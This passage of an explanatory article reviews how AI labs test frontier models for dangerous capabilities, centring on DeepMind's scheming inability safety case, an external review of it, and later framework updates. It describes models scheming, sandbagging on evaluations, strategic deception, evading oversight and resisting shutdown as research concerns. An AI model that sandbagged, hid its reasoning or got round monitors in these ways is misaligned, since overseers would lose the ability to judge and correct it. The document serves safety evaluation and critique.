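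The score for complete solutions rose from zero to 100% between one OpenAI model and a later one. A developer relying only on passes and failures would have had no warning, a problem Phuong's partial-progress methods were meant to solve.

The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The results may also overstate how well the models would do against a real company. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

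## Whether failed tests can show that a model is safe

GPT-4o's jump from 26 solved tasks to 79 shows that failed tests can badly understate what a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that any test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability. When a model fails, better software or further training might still produce a success, and testers cannot reliably tell how close they have come to the model's limit.

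### What a negative result assumes

*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), sets out what a developer must assume before treating a model's failure to show a dangerous ability in a test as evidence of safety. The developer must assume that it has thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that each test is a good stand-in for the dangerous task, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

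The assumption about stand-ins is stricter than it sounds. A failed test rules out the dangerous task only if this holds:

able to do the dangerous task ⇒ able to pass the test

A model's failure on a test proves little about its safety if it could cause the same harm without the tested skill. For example, failing Phuong's Bitcoin wallet task can rule out self-proliferation only if a model would need to set up a wallet, or do something equally difficult, to keep itself running.

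How hard it is to justify these assumptions depends on the threat. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, testers only need to be better than those people at finding its dangerous abilities. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training it specifically for the dangerous task, though they lose this advantage if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could meet this standard in principle, but current tests were extremely likely to miss something. If the worry is that the model will act on bad aims of its own, testers have to find nearly everything it can do, because it might use abilities they never discovered or deliberately underperform on the tests. Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify the assumptions in that case.

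Predicting the abilities of future models requires more assumptions. Google DeepMind's safety buffer, for instance, only works if warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability, but both could appear together if they come from the same improvement. Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to publish and justify all such assumptions, outside experts to check them, and regulators to halt development if the justification was inadequate.

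Each paper cites Phuong's 2024 work only once, in passing, and one does so to support the point that tests can show what a model can do. The argument about failed tests still applies to her team's main conclusion, which was a cautiously worded negative result.

Barnett and Thiergart wrote that a failed test is not strong evidence on its own that a model lacks an ability. It is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how well the testers elicit the ability. Suppose a model that lacks the ability fails 95% of the time, and a model that has it fails 30% of the time because the testers did too little to elicit it. Someone who initially thinks both cases equally likely should be about 76% confident after a failure that the model lacks the ability. If better elicitation cuts the 30% to 5%, that confidence rises to 95%. According to Barnett and Thiergart, however, nobody knows how often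 a model that has the ability would actually fail.

### The 2025 safety case

Phuong's next major paper made the step from failed tests to safety explicit. It contains a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and a conference on safe and ethical AI published it in its proceedings in July 2026. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, were concerned with scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues an aim that its developer did not intend. Their case is an inability argument. It accepts that a model's aims might be bad and tries to show that the model could not do severe harm anyway:

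1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. This model lacks at least one of them.
3. So this model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth here means the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness means the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings to achieve a goal, which is close to what the 2024 paper called self-reasoning. The team wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one situational awareness test, the model gets a task that needs a longer answer than its settings allow, and must notice the limit and deal with it.

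Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests. These passes did not invalidate the safety case, which did not require the model to fail every test. The stealth threshold was the ability of the most skilled humans, and passing two tests does not show that a model has reached it. For awareness, the team looked at whether the model succeeded across the set, and it failed eight of the eleven tests. The safety case also applies if the model lacks either ability. Phuong and colleagues concluded that a model that does not succeed on these tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming in real use.

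That claim is much stronger than any in the 2024 paper. It is also easier to criticise, because a reader can see which step to dispute.

### The outside review

In April 2026, a team led by Stephen Barrett published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026), a detailed review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model is safe because it is unable to scheme. Six reviewers used a method developed for assessing safety-critical systems, searching for anything that could defeat each step of the argument. They each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind played a small part. Phuong clarified what the main claim meant before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

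The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure, called the tests thoughtful and commended the decision to publish them. They found the paper unusually open about its dependence on tests and some of its weaknesses. Phuong's team had already listed many of the reviewers' doubts, including that its tests might be too specific and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy.

Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support for the safety case's conclusion that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. These verdicts are judgements that the reviewers declined to quantify. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but said its outputs were not directly useful.

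Nine of the eleven awareness tests check for much the same thing, whether a model notices that it must change a settings file to finish its task. The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests, so eight failures are much weaker evidence than eight independent failures would be. A model might also fail because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim that models can't act stealthily, and that another two were weak evidence against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, though the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

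The reviewers also objected that the team had tested a model, whereas a company deploys a system with memory, tools and access to its own files. Such a system may give the model information that it had to work out for itself in the tests. The reviewers overstated the point when they wrote that the tests cover the language model alone, since by their own description the model ran as an agent on a Linux machine. But the set-up was much simpler than real use, and most of the tests lasted a single session, so they would miss any awareness that builds up over time.

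### Sandbagging

A model that deliberately fails a test gets the same score as one that cannot pass it. Phuong's team acknowledged this, but the reviewers complained that the paper gave no argument for ruling out deliberate failure. They considered the reasoning circular. A model aware enough to recognise a test of awareness might be able to fail it on purpose and have a motive to do so, so the result is only trustworthy if the model lacks the ability being tested.

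Sandbagging also makes testing two abilities less of a safeguard than it seems. If each finding of inability had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But a model that sandbags on one set of tests would probably sandbag on the other, and poor scaffolding could lower both scores. The chance that both findings are wrong could then be close to 10%.

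Testing every generation of models partly addresses the circularity. If models improve gradually, as the safety buffer also assumes, one of them should start to pass some awareness tests before a later one can fail them on purpose, which would give the developer a warning.

By November 2025 Google DeepMind had begun to look for sandbagging directly. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, described automated checks in every area and a manual reading of transcripts from some areas. The testers found several transcripts in which the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but no examples of sandbagging. Such checks work best when a model writes down its real reasons. The company argued that Gemini 3 Pro generally did, and, using automatic measures, rated 99.85% of the transcripts as informative about the model's answers. That is reassuring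 about this model, but a model that could hide its reasoning would be harder to catch, and the safety case is meant to rule out such a model.

### The accidents used as counterexamples

Phuong's team set the threshold for stealth by comparing AI models to employees. The team reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. In the diagram of their safety case, they go further and claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues cited two disasters in response.

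In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

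The safety case does not define severe harm, and in separate work the company had said that society should decide where to draw the line. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's loss was under $500 million, so it is not a counterexample by the reviewers' own standard.

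Both were accidents, which limits what they can show about scheming. The CrowdStrike incident refutes the sentence in the diagram as written, because people under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm. It does not show that someone could cause such harm on purpose without much skill. A saboteur has to find an opportunity and avoid suspicion beforehand, whereas an accident needs only one of a huge number of routine changes to go wrong. Still, checks that miss an honest mistake may also miss sabotage, so the incident makes it less plausible that only the most skilled saboteurs could succeed.

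The reviewers briefly mention a third, more relevant case, the French bank Société Générale. In 2008 the bank announced that it had lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised bets hidden by one of its traders, well above the reviewers' threshold. They cite it as a case that did not involve top-level covert behaviour, but hiding positions of that size arguably took considerable skill, which would fit Phuong's premise fairly well.

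Better examples would not settle the matter, because the comparison with employees also has problems. AI models can act faster than people and produce more work than anyone can check, and companies have a financial incentive to supervise them less. Phuong's team had listed these doubts, but the reviewers complained that the team had neither resolved them nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

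### Research paper or release decision

Barrett and colleagues judged the paper by the standard for deploying a system that could cause severe harm. To guard against the original authors' bias, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. To meet this standard, engineers typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot do. Even with no failures, it would take about three billion independent trials to be 95% confident of such a low rate.

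No AI company's tests come close to this, and the reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the field. If the paper was exploratory research, some of the criticisms are much weaker, such as those about the missing hazard log and the missing targets for reducing risk. The narrow range of tests is a problem either way, because it bears on whether "almost certainly incapable" is true. The phrase is still in the abstract published in July 2026, though the authors may have finalised the text before the review came out.

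The reviewers could not tell which kind of document they were reading. Google's summary of its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but does not make clear whether the decision to release the model depended on it. The report on Gemini 3 Pro is clearer. That model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, and Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the relevant critical capability levels. The company called this work exploratory and said it did not tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

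Whatever the formal status of the tests, Google DeepMind used the inability argument in practice to discount a worrying result from outside testers. The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company accepted that this might affect users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

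### Disclosure and the later frameworks

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It added harmful manipulation, filling the gap on persuasion that critics had noticed in the first version. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), it also covered the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or changing it.

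The company's new manipulation study had 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot told to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results did not come near the alert threshold. The flashcards provide a baseline, which the 2024 click rates lacked.

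Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber-security by solving 11 of 12 hard exercises, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. The company then tested the model on 13 new exercises that simulate whole attacks. It completed none of them, and the company concluded that it was still below the critical level. The testers ran 75 attempts at each exercise, compared with ten in Phuong's 2024 set, so this negative result deserves more weight than the early ones, though it was still a preliminary result from a new set of tests.

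The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for biological and similar weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it, even though it scored higher on some biology questions. Google DeepMind had meanwhile changed its method to focus on expected harm in the real world. The new method may well be better, but an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the difference in results came from the model and how much from the method. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

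The report summarises the work of outside testers in several areas and describes their findings as consistent with Google's own, but it does not name the testers. One critic gave Google credit for publishing its safety results together with the model, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5, but could not understand why the testers had to be anonymous. Named testers could at least confirm the basic facts, but as it stands readers have to trust Google's account of the outside testing.

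In April 2026, days before the review appeared, Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" in version 3.1 of the framework, for harm that is significant but less than severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness. Before releasing a model that reaches it, the company must judge that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, or that the model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. Some high-risk uses inside the company require the same judgement.

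Under the new version, if the company assesses that a model has reached none of the levels, it will deem the risk acceptable for further development and release. Barnett and Thiergart warned against this inference. The company tries to guard against under-elicitation by testing with suitable scaffolding and computing power, and it can test more often if progress outpaces the safety buffer. But it also acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

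Google has since become more cautious with at least one model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is much longer than the Gemini 3 Pro report and covers more kinds of evidence. Besides tests of ability, it has sections on deliberate underperformance, the key assumptions behind Google's assessment of loss of control, and whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions.
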